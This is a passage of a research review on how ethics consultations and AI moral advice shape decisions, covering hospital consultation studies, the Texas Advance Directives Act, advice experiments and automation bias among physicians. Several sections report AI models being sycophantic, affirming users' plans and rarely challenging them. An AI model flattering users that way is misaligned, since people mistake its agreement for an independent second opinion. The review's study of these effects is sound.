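Consultants don't always recommend a course of action. *Is there a need for a clear advice?* (Schmitz, Groß and Pauli, 2021) analyzed 243 consultations over eleven years at the university hospital in Aachen, Germany. The hospital's service always begins with a meeting in which a consultant helps the participants find their own solution. It gives a recommendation if the participants ask for one or settle on something the consultants consider ethically unsupportable.

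The second situation never arose. Of the 236 consultations with a documented result, 131 ended in a recommendation, and every time it was because someone had asked. How often they asked varied a good deal:

| Consultations | Share ending in a recommendation |
|---|---|
| A physician requested the consultation | 62% |
| Someone else requested it | 26% |
| Ward without regular ethics rounds | 63% |
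| Ward with regular ethics rounds | 43% |
| No relatives at the meeting | 72% |
| Relatives at the meeting | 47% |

In ethics rounds, the whole ward team discusses the ethical side of each patient's care, usually with an ethicist present. Schmitz and colleagues suggest that rounds may change how much decision-making authority clinicians attribute to themselves, so that they need concrete advice less often. That is plausible, but the wards were not randomly chosen, so something else about neurology and pediatrics, which had no rounds, might explain their high rates of recommendation.

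The study has no data on whether anyone followed the advice, but nearly half of the cases ended without a recommendation. Recommendations were somewhat less likely when there was interpersonal conflict. The AI system in Mrs. Dahl's case gave its verdict unasked, before any discussion, to a physician who was alone. In Aachen, physicians in meetings without relatives were most inclined to ask for a verdict, but the service still had them discuss the case first.

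### How a recommendation comes to settle a case

The most obvious mechanism is the note in the medical record, which shows when a physician has departed from the advice. Orr and Shelton report a general consensus that consultants should always document a consultation in the record, although writers have paid little attention to how. In *Ethicists' recommendations aren't always accepted* (2013), Kayhan Parsi, a bioethicist at Loyola University Chicago, says that attending physicians who decline the advice "should have a very good reason, and indicate such in the record," which is much the same expectation as the AMA's.

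It is hard to tell how much the note adds, because if consultants always write one, there are no cases without a note for comparison. The note can also fail, as it did at one German university hospital, where participants came away from the consultation unsure what had been decided and the written report did not clear up the misunderstandings.

Institutional backing explains why the same advice carries more weight in some hospitals than in others. For *"We Are Not the Ethics Police"* (2023), the sociologist Will Schupmann interviewed 31 clinical ethicists across the United States in 2021. He looked at how they try to secure a place in medical decisions by acquiring expertise, obtaining administrative authority and building trust with staff, and found that they met obstacles to all three.

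Relias Media's *Do Clinicians Follow Ethics Recommendations?*, a trade-press account of the interviews, reports that some hospital ethicists received hundreds of requests a year and that clinicians, administrators and attorneys deferred to them. Others had few requests and little support, and struggled to get clinicians to follow their advice. In some hospitals, physicians preferred the guidance of risk managers, who try to protect the hospital from lawsuits and other losses. In others, attorneys brought in an ethicist whenever a clinician asked them about a case.

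Ethicists without medical training found it harder to persuade clinical teams. One of them usually asked a colleague who was also a clinician to deliver the recommendations to doctors. If physicians would have resisted the same recommendation, given for the same reasons, from the ethicist, they are responding to who delivers it. Another ethicist began consultations by assuring the team that physicians still made the final decision. In that hospital the advisory label may have increased the ethicist's influence, because clinicians are more willing to ask for a consultation when they don't expect to lose control of the case. These are the ethicists' accounts, and the physicians might describe their reasons differently.

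Some hospitals also require an ethics consultation in certain cases. Of 36 leading US academic teaching hospitals, 18 had such a policy, and only two-thirds of those had put it in writing. The most common triggers were a family's request for treatment that might be inappropriate and decisions for patients who lacked decision-making capacity and had no one to speak for them. The University of Vermont Medical Center requires a consultation when a patient is considering an abortion at 22 weeks or later.

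A mandatory policy requires physicians to ask for ethics advice but leaves them free to reject it. Without one, a family's prospects can depend on which physician is on duty, since one might call an ethicist at the first sign of conflict and another might settle the matter alone. The policy also brings in physicians who never wanted help. The follow rates from Germany and New York come mostly from people who chose to ask, so they may be too high for people who are required to. An AI system that issues a recommendation in every case is closer to the mandatory arrangement.

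Fear of litigation has less predictable effects. Marcus, Shank and colleagues (2015) analyzed health care professionals' written answers to a case-based survey. The respondents thought that an ethics committee should mediate rather than prescribe, but legal exposure mattered more to them than ethical theory, and they seemed to value mediation mainly as a way to avoid a legal fight. *Ethicists can counter clinicians perceptions of consults as unhelpful* reports that some clinicians think the ethics committee exists mostly to protect the hospital from liability. A physician with this view may follow a recommendation she disagrees with because she expects it to protect her legally. But the same fear can lead her to ignore the ethicist if the hospital's risk manager recommends something safer.

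The last mechanism is relief. Norwegian researchers interviewed 15 doctors who had taken end-of-life decisions to an ethics committee, or whose teams had. Some wanted concrete advice or a discussion among people outside the case. Others wanted moral backing for decisions they had already made. In a separate set of eight interviews, clinicians mentioned the chance to share responsibility, and support for withholding a medically indicated treatment.

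A committee that backs a decision already made doesn't change it, but may make a considerable difference to the physician, who feels that others share the responsibility. Yet the committee's role is only advisory, and Martin Smith, who directed clinical ethics at the Cleveland Clinic, says in *Ethicists' recommendations aren't always accepted* that the patient, family and clinicians remain responsible for their own decisions. A physician can therefore seek a consultation to share responsibility that remains entirely hers under the advisory rule.

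### Recommendations that people ignored

Smith also describes a consultation that failed to settle the case. The primary physician wanted to write a DNR order for a terminally ill patient in intensive care with multiple organ failure, but the family objected. A subcommittee of the ethics committee met with the family and the clinicians and spent many hours on the case. It concluded that the physician could write the order without the family's consent, but the physician then decided not to write it.

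The physician declined to act on her own original recommendation even though the committee supported it and had given her permission. The family's opposition apparently mattered more. This is a single case, but it shows that a formal review with institutional backing can leave the decider quite free.

Staff in different roles also differ on whether ethics recommendations are followed. Cederquist, LaBuzetta and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying disincentives to ethics consultation requests*, surveyed staff at the University of California San Diego's hospitals. Among respondents, 92.6% of physicians believed that the team had acted on the consultant's recommendations, compared with 73.2% of nurses and 71.4% of advance practice providers, a group that includes nurse practitioners. One nurse wrote that ethics was "powerless in the face of powerful surgeons", and another that it "just rubberstamps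 for the doctors."

The gap is uncertain because response rates ranged from 5.5% to about 12% across the groups, and the advance practice figure comes from 14 people. The published table also gives identical counts for a separate question about whether the consultation was timely, so one of the two rows may be a mistake. If the gap is real, it raises a doubt about the San Antonio results, which relied partly on physicians' reports of their own conduct.

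Physicians can also prevent a recommendation from being made. Schupmann's interviewees described a department chair who told clinicians never to call ethics, and an attending physician who had discouraged a group of nurses from calling earlier. One nurse feared losing her job after reporting concerns about informed consent. In San Diego, Cederquist and colleagues asked staff who had never requested a consultation why not, and 16.9% of the nurses and 2.7% of the physicians said they did not think the attending physician would agree. Follow rates exclude these cases because nobody gave any advice. Consultants who were already involved might also hold back. One ethicist considered taking a concern to the chief medical officer but worried that the attending physician would stop calling.

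### The Texas Advance Directives Act

Texas law gives a committee's conclusion much more force than elsewhere. Under the Texas Advance Directives Act of 1999, a physician who refuses to honor a treatment decision made by or for a patient can take the dispute to the hospital's ethics or medical committee. The physician may not sit on the committee, the family may attend the meeting, and the hospital must continue life-sustaining treatment during the review. If the committee agrees that the treatment is inappropriate, the hospital must help look for another physician or facility willing to provide it. If the patient has not been transferred by the end of a waiting period, the hospital may stop the treatment over the family's objection.

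The family can ask a court for more time. The court grants it only if there is a reasonable expectation of finding a willing provider, so the judge does not decide whether the committee was right.

The Act also protects a physician or hospital that follows the procedure from civil and criminal liability for the refusal, and from discipline by the licensing board. A physician who refuses to honor the family's decision without going through the committee does not get this protection.

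The legislature amended the procedure in 2023, effective September 1. It now covers only patients who are incompetent or cannot communicate. The hospital must give the family at least seven days' notice of the meeting, up from 48 hours, and the waiting period after the committee's written decision has risen from 10 days to 25. The amendment kept the immunity and requires hospitals to report their use of the process to the state.

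Suppose Mrs. Dahl were in a Texas hospital and both her children wanted another month of ventilation, which her physician refused to provide. The committee's approval of that refusal would not oblige the physician to stop ventilation, so for the physician it would still be advice, though it would come with legal immunity. Mrs. Dahl's children would have 25 days to find another hospital. The committee's decision can thus be optional for the physician and close to final for the family, so anyone who calls a committee "advisory" ought to say who is free to reject its decisions.

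### The missing comparison

Hospital records seldom show how often people change their plans after receiving advice, because the records usually begin when someone asks for help. By then, the person making the decision may have a full plan, a partial plan or none. The San Antonio researchers came closest to measuring this by comparing charts with what physicians said they had intended.

The effect of the advice itself is harder to measure. This requires similar cases in which consultants made opposite recommendations, but consultants recommend what they think is right for each patient. A patient whose consultant advises withdrawing treatment probably has a worse prognosis, or clearer wishes, than one whose consultant advises waiting, and those facts would have influenced the physician anyway. Schneiderman and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning consultations at random, but that measured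 the effect of consultation as a whole. A hospital could not reasonably randomize the advice too, since some families would receive the opposite of what their consultant believed, though researchers can do something similar with invented cases.

A hospital could, however, ask each physician to record a provisional decision and the reason for it before the consultation. This would take a few minutes, and the hospital could then count how many of the physicians who followed the advice had first planned to do something else.

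## Experiments on whether AI moral advice changes people's judgments

Researchers can measure the effect of advice directly by giving people invented dilemmas and randomly assigning them opposite advice. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) did this in *The moral authority of ChatGPT* three weeks after OpenAI released the chatbot, and later experiments often build on theirs.

### Opposite advice about the trolley problem

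Krügel and his co-authors first asked ChatGPT, in various wordings, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it, apparently at random. They kept three answers on each side as examples of real chatbot advice.

They then recruited US residents online and told each one about a runaway trolley that is about to kill five people. In the "switch" version, someone can divert the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person. In the "bridge" version, someone can stop it by pushing a large stranger off a bridge. Each participant read one of the six answers before judging whether the sacrifice was right. The researchers told some participants that the answer came from ChatGPT, "an AI-powered chatbot", and the rest that it came from a moral adviser.

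Most people ordinarily reject pushing the stranger. But when the advice was attributed to ChatGPT, 63% of those advised to push called it right, compared with 25% of those advised against it, a difference of 38 percentage points. For the moral adviser, the figures were 72% and 17%, a difference of 55 points. Advice also had a significant effect in the switch version.

Krügel and colleagues describe the effect as almost the same for both sources. That seems to understate the gap in the bridge version, since 38 is well below 55 and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.054). Naming the chatbot may have weakened its advice somewhat, but most of the effect remained.

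The researchers recruited 1,851 people but analysed only the 767 who could afterwards identify both their adviser and its advice. This is reasonable if the aim is to study people who registered the advice, but it may exaggerate the effect. Someone who approved of pushing despite advice against it might later misremember the advice as having agreed with them, and the researchers would then have excluded a person whom the advice had not persuaded.

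When asked whether they would have made the same judgment without advice, 80% of participants said yes. That figure alone is little evidence of self-deception. People whose answer depends on the advice would still have given one of the two answers without it, so only a recommendation for the other answer changes their judgment, and about half of them will happen to receive it. An advice effect of 38 points therefore requires only about 19% of participants to have changed their answer, which is consistent with the 20% who did not say they would have judged the same.

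Better evidence comes from the judgments that participants thought they would have made without advice. In both dilemmas and with both sources, those who had read advice for the sacrifice still favored it more than those who had read advice against it. Random assignment should have made the groups similar before the advice, so some participants must have been wrong about how they would have judged without it. Participants were a little less confident about others, with 67% thinking that other participants would have judged the same without advice.

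### Advice with the argument removed

People might have followed ChatGPT's advice because its arguments were good, in which case the advice would have worked through their own judgment. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) tested this in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*. They reused two of the earlier answers about the bridge dilemma, and gave some participants the full answer and others only the recommendation. They analyzed the 1,269 participants who passed the same kind of check as before.

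| Source and form of the advice | Called pushing right when advised to push | Called pushing right when advised against it | Advice effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral adviser, with argument | 75% | 18% | 57 points |
| Moral adviser, recommendation only | 78% | 19% | 59 points |
| ChatGPT, with argument | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| ChatGPT, recommendation only | 77% | 23% | 54 points |

Adding an argument to the advice made no significant difference for either source, and the difference that did appear favored advice without one. Participants did notice the arguments, because they rated advice that included one as more plausible.

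Krügel and colleagues think that people follow such advice because it offers an easy escape from a dilemma. Both options are bad and choosing between them is distressing, so any recommendation brings relief, and people justify following it afterwards. As evidence, the researchers cite ratings by participants who took the advice. These participants thought ChatGPT had less moral authority than the moral adviser but found its advice more plausible, although the wording was identical. The researchers interpret this as participants exaggerating the plausibility to make up for ChatGPT's lesser authority.

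The explanation fits the data, but the experiment didn't measure distress or compare the dilemma with an easy choice. The plausibility ratings could also be due to people expecting little from a chatbot in May 2023, when the experiment ran, and being pleasantly surprised.

The trolley dilemma also has a flaw as a test of whether arguments matter. The question already contains the main argument for pushing, that five lives are more than one. A participant who reads only "push" can quickly supply that argument, and may have thought about it as much as someone who read the full answer.

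### Everyday dilemmas and an adviser with a bad record

Landes and colleagues used everyday dilemmas. In one, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then discovers that it would sell for $300 online. Participants marked what the person should do on a 100-point slider from the selfish option to the generous one.

In the first of three studies, 189 people in the UK read six moral dilemmas, each with four sentences of advice written by GPT-4o. The researchers presented the adviser either as ChatGPT or as "Frederick Shields", a man with a PhD in philosophy. Answers were about 13 points more selfish after selfish advice than after generous advice. The label made no significant difference, even though participants rated the philosopher as more reliable.

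The second study tested whether an adviser's past performance mattered. Its 490 participants first judged a dilemma and then tried out "AdviceAI", which was GPT-4o instructed to be either very useful or useless. When one participant asked the useless version what to do about teammates who weren't doing their share of the work, it suggested interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plants. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants rated the quality of the useless version's advice at −33 on average and the useful version's at 38.

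AdviceAI then appeared to give advice on the original dilemma, always using one of the sensible passages from the first study, and participants judged the dilemma again. Selfish and generous advice moved answers about 24 points apart when it came from the useful adviser and 29 points apart when it came from the useless one, a difference that was not significant.

These effects may not be typical in size, because the researchers chose two dilemmas in which advice had already influenced people's judgments. The useless adviser's rating had recovered to about zero by the end, so participants seem to have judged it largely by its latest answer. If people generally do this, an adviser's record of bad advice will do little to stop them from following it. That is a reason for hospitals to vet an AI adviser as Loma Linda vets its ethics consultants.

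In the third study, 663 people received only selfish advice. One group read it with the original reasons. Another read it without reasons, followed by a neutral retelling of the dilemma that kept the length about the same. The last group read it with absurd reasons, for example that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold for only $200, and that fortune-telling squirrels favored the higher price.

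Advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with none. Across those two groups, the average answer moved from 25.3 on the generous side of the slider to 16.9. With absurd reasons, answers instead moved about 7 points toward generosity.

Landes and colleagues say that people defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly. A recommendation influences them whether or not it comes with reasons, though obvious nonsense puts them off. Landes and colleagues suggest that people merely check whether the advice "seems good enough", much as they might glance over a routine email drafted by an AI.

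The first half of this conclusion is less secure than the second. Most people could think of the good reasons themselves, such as that an extra $100 is useful and that an uncle will understand. A reason that told them something new might have worked better. The researchers also designed the study to detect a modest difference between groups, so it could have missed a smaller one. They had not predicted before the study that the absurd reasons would backfire.

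The shifts were also small. The average answer in the third study stayed well on the generous side, and a person can move a slider by eight points without changing what they would do. Landes and colleagues describe the persuasion as far from overriding.

If the AI system had mixed up two patients' wishes, Mrs. Dahl's physician would not catch the mistake with a quick check for nonsense, because the recommendation would still look sensible.

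### What people say about AI advisers

Other experiments have found that people distrust AI moral advice. In *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (2025), Myers and Everett report four studies with 2,604 participants in all. In the first two, participants read dilemmas, such as whether to smother a crying baby to keep soldiers from finding people hiding in a cellar, and then read advice from either a human expert or an AI. They trusted the AI less than the human even when both gave the same advice, and were less willing to rely on it for other issues. Even among participants who agreed with the advice, those advised by the AI expected to agree with their advisor less often in future than those advised by the human.

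These participants gave their own judgment before they saw the advice, so the results show what they thought of the adviser, not whether the advice changed their minds. People can evidently distrust an adviser and still be influenced by it. In the first study by Landes and colleagues, participants rated the AI as less reliable than the philosopher but changed their judgments just as much in response to its advice. Distrust may still stop someone from asking a chatbot for moral advice, but people lose that protection when a hospital displays a recommendation in every case.

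### A staged AI and a unanimous group

*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) compares an AI's influence with that of a group that unanimously disagrees with the participant. It adapts the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments, in which actors all gave the same wrong answer before a real participant replied. In the new version, 165 people in Russia judged 18 trolley-style dilemmas. One group did so on a video call with six actors. Two other groups heard an AI's answers, one with a sentence or two of ethical reasoning and one without, and a control group heard no one else's answers. In 12 of the dilemmas, the actors or the AI gave answers that went against accepted moral norms.

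An assistant staged the AI by playing recordings in a robotic voice, which kept the wording the same for everyone. This is a fair way to test how people respond to what they believe is an AI, but it can't show how they respond to one that adapts to them.

Venerina and colleagues conclude that an AI that gives reasons sways people about as much as the human group does, and that an AI without reasons sways them less. This conclusion depends on how one reads their index of conformity. At one point they define it as the share of a participant's answers that matched those of the AI or the group. But a share cannot be above 1, and they report scores of 1.12 for the human group, 1.23 for the AI with reasons and 1.56 for the AI without reasons. Later they define the index as the average distance between participants' answers and "predicted" answers derived from the control group, and they take a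 shorter distance to mean more conformity.

Taken literally, that is backwards, because the control group had no one to conform to, so people whose answers stayed close to the control group's had resisted. The index makes sense only if the "predicted" answers are the ones in the script, which the researchers wrote to oppose the control group's answers. They probably meant this, because it fits their interviews, in which people who heard the AI alone called it soulless or poorly trained, while people who heard its reasons described it as a guide.

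Venerina and colleagues also call the choices binary, although their materials use a five-point scale. They state that the group who heard the AI's reasons conformed less than the human group, but in the next sentence they state that the two groups did not differ. Their supplementary table supports the second statement.

Participants answered aloud and also wrote their answers down privately. In the human group, 56% of the spoken answers differed markedly from the written ones, so people often agreed aloud with the others while privately keeping their own opinion. The figure was 2.6% for the AI with reasons, and Venerina and colleagues infer that the AI's reasons had really changed people's minds. But the figure was even lower, at 0.8%, for the AI alone, which they say had much less influence. A simpler explanation for both low figures is that people feel no need to agree with a machine out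 of politeness.

If the index measures what the researchers intended, reasons made a difference here but not in the experiments by Krügel and colleagues or Landes and colleagues. The type of advice might explain the difference. An answer that conflicts with ordinary morality looks like a malfunction, and a sentence about ethical principles may reassure people enough to take it seriously. One participant who heard the reasons said there had been "something of a hint" in them but that the decision had been entirely their own.

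### A live conversation about real money

In all of these experiments, the test advice was fixed and the problem was imaginary. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) instead studied live conversations about a real decision. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and chose how much of the prize they would donate to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. The researchers promised to carry out the winner's decision. Before participants decided, the researchers randomly assigned them to a live text chat with ChatGPT-5.5, a live text chat with another participant, or no advice. The final sample was 572 people, of whom about 423 made a donation decision and the rest served as advisers.

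Donations did not differ significantly. They averaged £25.80 after a chat with the AI, £28.30 after a chat with a person and £30.40 without advice.

People rated the AI as more rational than the human advisers (5.8 against 4.5 on a seven-point scale), more trustworthy (5.6 against 4.4) and more convincing (5.0 against 3.5), so a low opinion of the AI does not explain this result. The AI also wrote about 525 words per conversation, compared with 65 for the humans, and people said it had changed their minds slightly more. Myers and Everett found the opposite attitude, perhaps because their participants imagined a human expert, while the participants here met a stranger who was paid to take part in the study. The ratings are not a good guide to influence in either case.

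Maier and colleagues suggest that donations did not differ because the model and the human advisers gave similar advice. When the model named a sum in conversation, it suggested £36.70 on average, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. The human advisers came from the same population as the people they advised, so it makes sense that they had similar ideas about giving. The model apparently arrived at a similar figure by adapting to the person it was talking to. When Maier and colleagues asked it directly how to split the money, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversation, it affirmed what the person was doing 87% of the time, compared with 47% for human advisers, and never openly challenged it.

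This is a good explanation of why the two kinds of adviser produced similar donations, and it limits what the null result can show. An adviser that mostly endorses a person's plan gives that person little to accept or resist. The researchers also didn't assign the direction of the advice, so the experiment measures the effect of having an adviser on the average donation, not the effect of the advice itself. That average could stay the same if some people gave more after a chat and others gave less. Large shifts like these are unlikely, though, because the sum people had in mind before the chat accounted for roughly two-thirds of the variation in what they gave.

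The comparison with no advice is also less certain than the comparison with human advice. The figures imply a 95% confidence interval for the effect of the AI chat from about £10 less to £1 more, and £10 is a third of the average donation without advice. Maier and colleagues calculated Bayes factors, which express how much better the data fit "no difference" than "some difference". The factor was 5.2 for AI against human advice, which is moderate evidence that they have the same effect, but only 2.4 for AI against no advice, which is weak evidence.

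People who received advice had also written down a provisional split before the chat, which may have made them reluctant to change it. But participants in the second and third studies by Landes and colleagues had committed themselves in the same way and still changed their judgments.

### Advice that promotes dishonesty or flatters

In *Corrupted by algorithms?* (2024), Leib and colleagues found that advice promoting dishonesty made people more dishonest in a task with real payoffs, whether a human or an AI had written it. This is evidence against the view that people follow advice only when no money is at stake. The advice clearly favored one choice, and participants read it as text and could not reply.

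Sycophantic advice, which tells people what they want to hear, could do a different kind of harm. Cheng and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2026 that sycophantic AI reduces people's intentions to act for others' benefit and makes them more dependent on it. They also found that AI is more sycophantic than people, but Maier and colleagues object that nearly all the human comparison data came from Reddit, a discussion site where users expect to argue. The live-chat experiment avoids that problem because its human advisers had much the same instructions as the model, and the AI was still more sycophantic.

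Donations were lowest after the AI chats, as we would expect if sycophancy makes people less generous, but the difference could easily be chance. The two experiments also measured different things. Cheng and colleagues' result concerns intentions, which people don't always act on.

### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Sample | Design | Stakes | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krügel and colleagues, first experiment | 767 | Fixed advice for or against a sacrifice, from ChatGPT or a moral adviser | Imaginary | Judgment after the advice | Bridge dilemma: advice effect of 38 points (ChatGPT) and 55 points (moral adviser) |
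| Krügel and colleagues, second experiment | 1,269 | The same for the bridge dilemma, with or without an argument | Imaginary | Judgment after the advice | Advice effects of 43 to 59 points, and no significant benefit from the argument |
| Landes and colleagues, first study | 189 | Fixed selfish or generous advice, from an AI or a philosopher | Imaginary | Slider after the advice | About 13 points out of 100, whatever the label |
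| Landes and colleagues, second study | 490 | Practice chat with a useful or useless AI, then fixed advice | Imaginary | Slider before and after | 24 points (useful AI) and 29 points (useless AI) |
| Landes and colleagues, third study | 663 | Selfish advice with good, no or absurd reasons | Imaginary | Slider before and after | About 8 points toward the advice with good or no reasons, 7 points away from it with absurd ones |
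| Myers and Everett | 2,604 over four studies | In the first two studies, the same advice from an AI or a human | Imaginary | Stated trust | Less trust in the AI |
| Venerina and colleagues | 165 | Staged AI or a group of actors, against accepted norms | Imaginary | Distance from "predicted" answers | AI with reasons about equal to the group, if the index means what they intended |
| Maier and colleagues | 572, of whom about 423 decided | Live chat with an AI or a person, or no advice | A share of £97 for the lottery winner | Donation | No significant difference |

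The experiments that found an effect differ from the live chat in several ways, the most important of which is probably who chose the direction of the advice. Krügel and colleagues and Landes and colleagues chose it in advance, so many participants received advice they would not have given themselves. In the live chat, the participant's own views shaped what the model said. Leib and colleagues' result supports this explanation, because their experiment combined real payoffs with advice that pushed one way, and behavior changed.

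The effect of advice may also depend on how settled people's views were beforehand. Few people have decided what they would do in the footbridge version of the trolley problem, but most have some idea of how much they give to charity. The answer format also affects how large an effect looks. A slight change of opinion can reverse a yes-or-no answer but would move a slider only a few points.

An experiment could separate these explanations by having participants chat live with a model before deciding how much real money to donate. Researchers would instruct the model to argue for larger donations with half of the participants and for smaller donations with the other half. If donations still did not differ between the two groups, that would be much stronger evidence that people resist AI moral advice when the decision is their own.

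All of these results also come from members of the public in a single session. They don't show how long a changed judgment lasts. Measuring that requires a trial in which participants are contacted again weeks later.

Mrs. Dahl's physician could be in either situation, depending on what she types. If she enters only the facts, her opinion doesn't affect the system's recommendation, and she is in much the same position as someone reading advice about the trolley problem. If she adds that she is inclined to wait another month, a sycophantic system may well recommend waiting. The recommendation would then have had little influence on her decision, but she might become more confident in that decision because she mistook the system's agreement for an independent second opinion.

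## Experiments on professionals who follow wrong machine recommendations

The trolley and laptop experiments asked members of the public questions with no agreed answer. Professionals have training they can rely on, and in many of their cases researchers can check the answer against an exam key or a later laboratory test, then count how often professionals adopt a machine's mistake.

### How researchers measure automation bias

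In an early experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, 1999) compared people who did a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid that was usually right. People without the aid did better on the monitoring part of the task. People with the aid made errors of omission, missing events that the computer failed to flag, and errors of commission, following its advice even when reliable instruments contradicted it. Mrs. Dahl's physician would make an error of omission if the system overlooked a clinic note about Mrs. Dahl's wishes and the physician never looked for one. The physician would make an error of commission if the system attributed another patient's wishes to Mrs. Dahl and the physician stopped the ventilator because of it.

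Medical researchers often count errors of commission, the cases in which a professional abandons a right answer after seeing a wrong recommendation. The professional answers a case alone, sees a recommendation, and answers again, either immediately or weeks later. The researchers plant some wrong recommendations or rely on the system's own mistakes. Goddard and colleagues proposed counting errors this way in a 2012 review. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, report that the studies in that review found rates of 6% to 11%.

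Like the switch rate, this count requires each person's unaided answer. Researchers can plant as many errors as they need, while a system's own errors are more realistic but may be rare.

Strictly speaking, the count measures over-reliance, not automation bias, since a physician may check a wrong recommendation carefully and still find it convincing.

### Physicians who saw an answer with citations

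Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave multiple-choice dermatology questions to 46 physicians from 21 countries. The physicians first answered alone, then saw a language model's answer and up to five passages the model had cited from clinical guidelines and a textbook. They rated whether each passage supported the model's answer, then kept or changed their own. The model's output was only advisory, and the invitation did not mention that some of the model's answers were wrong.

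Across 736 decisions, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. They changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones.

Whether they changed an answer depended heavily on what they thought of the citations:

| | At least one citation seemed to support the model | No citation seemed to support it |
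|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, model right: adopted the model's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, model wrong: kept her own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians had good reason to take the citations seriously. On the questions that three physicians rated, the model was right 92.9% of the time when at least two of them saw a supporting citation, and 65.8% of the time otherwise.

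When a citation seemed to support the model, physicians adopted its correct answers 77% of the time, but they also gave up their own correct answers 65% of the time. Without a convincing citation, the figures were 34% and 8%, so physicians changed their minds less often but were better at telling good advice from bad.

Accuracy still rose because the model was usually right when it disagreed with a physician. In cases with a convincing citation, physicians corrected 93 errors and introduced 15. With a weaker model, the same behavior would do harm. Suppose a physician and a model disagree in 100 cases, and the model is right in 40 and the physician in 60. At the rates for convincing citations, she would correct about 31 errors and abandon about 39 right answers. At the rates for the other cases, she would correct about 14 errors and abandon about 5 right answers.

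These physicians would have done better by always deferring to the model. Going by the counts, the model was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), compared with 82.6% for the physicians. This supports Enoch's argument that deferring can protect other people from one's own mistakes. But establishing that the model was the better judge required an exam key.

The finding about resistance to wrong advice is imprecise because it rests on 23 decisions with a convincing citation. The 95% confidence interval for the 35% runs from 17% to 53%. Chanda and colleagues also didn't assign good and bad citations at random. Physicians rated the passages after seeing the model's answer, so those who were already persuaded may have rated its citations generously. Citations probably have some effect of their own, since Chanda and colleagues cite an experiment in which even randomly selected citations raised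 people's stated trust in a model's answers. But when Krügel and colleagues randomly added arguments to trolley advice, the arguments made no significant difference.

*Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) also found that citations attract trust. Three physicians assessed answers to 315 cases. When they preferred the reasoning of a model that could use search and other tools, it was most often because the model cited literature or guidelines. They ranked this model's answer first of three in 49 of the 205 cases it got wrong. This is weak evidence of over-reliance, because the physicians had to rank one answer first even if all three were poor.

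### Explanations and stereotypes

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned clinicians to different kinds of AI advice on written cases to test whether explanations helped them catch the AI's mistakes. *AI CONSILIUM* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) notes that systematically biased recommendations made the clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and that visual explanations did not eliminate the harm. It also cites a study in which explanations written by a language model increased physicians' agreement with its diagnoses, even though the explanations contained errors. Explanations expose a mistake only to readers who can recognize it, and may make the recommendation more convincing to others.

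People may also follow advice selectively. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's prediction than the same prediction from a human expert. In one experiment, they were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about a group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. But this pattern did not appear when Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the test with civil servants. They suggest that a recent scandal over a discriminatory algorithm in the childcare benefits system had made officials more alert. It is therefore still uncertain whether officials normally follow advice selectively.

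If physicians more readily accept recommendations that match what they already believe, an average follow rate would not show it. Mrs. Dahl's physician might question most recommendations but readily accept one that treats the son as a relative in denial, because the physician already thinks of sons that way.

### Why some studies report very small effects

Two recent pathology studies seem to show that professionals rarely abandon a right answer for a wrong one. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology professionals to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images, and again at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. An estimate counted as correct if it was on the right side of 25%, a threshold for one kind of DNA sequencing. In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates, or 7%, the professional changed from a correct estimate to an incorrect one after seeing a wrong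 AI estimate.

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, report an even lower rate. Eight pathologists each diagnosed 658 cases with and without an AI system, in random order and four weeks apart. Their accuracy was 91.7% with the system and 83.2% without it. They gave up a correct diagnosis for the system's wrong one in only 12 of 5,264 assisted readings, or 0.2%.

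Both percentages include every assisted decision. In most of these, the professional could not have abandoned a right answer for a wrong recommendation, because the AI was right or the professional was already wrong. Guo and colleagues' system was wrong in only 120 readings, from 15 cases that all eight pathologists read. The final diagnosis matched the system's error in 93 of the 120, but in 81 of those the pathologist had also been wrong without the system. In 34 of the 120 readings, the pathologist had been right alone, and in 12 of those 34, or 35%, the pathologist gave up the right diagnosis.

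The same calculation for the dermatology questions gives 17 of 48, which is also 35%.

| Study | Assisted decisions | Right answers abandoned after wrong advice | Share of all assisted decisions | Share of cases in which the professional was right and the machine wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosbach and colleagues | 560 | 38 | 7% | — |
| Chanda and colleagues | 736 | 17 | 2% | 35% |
| Guo and colleagues | 5,264 | 12 | 0.2% | 35% |

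The match at 35% is partly luck, since both figures rest on few decisions, but the two studies still agree much better than their headline results suggest. The share of all decisions is the better guide to how much harm a system does, and it will be low whenever the system is rarely wrong. The last column is more relevant to the advisory label, which depends on the decider being able to catch the system's mistakes. In both studies, professionals who had the right answer gave it up about a third of the time.

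The 7% may be too high. Everyone in that study worked alone first and then with the AI, and nobody repeated the task alone. Some people whose estimates were close to 25% might have crossed the threshold on a second attempt anyway.

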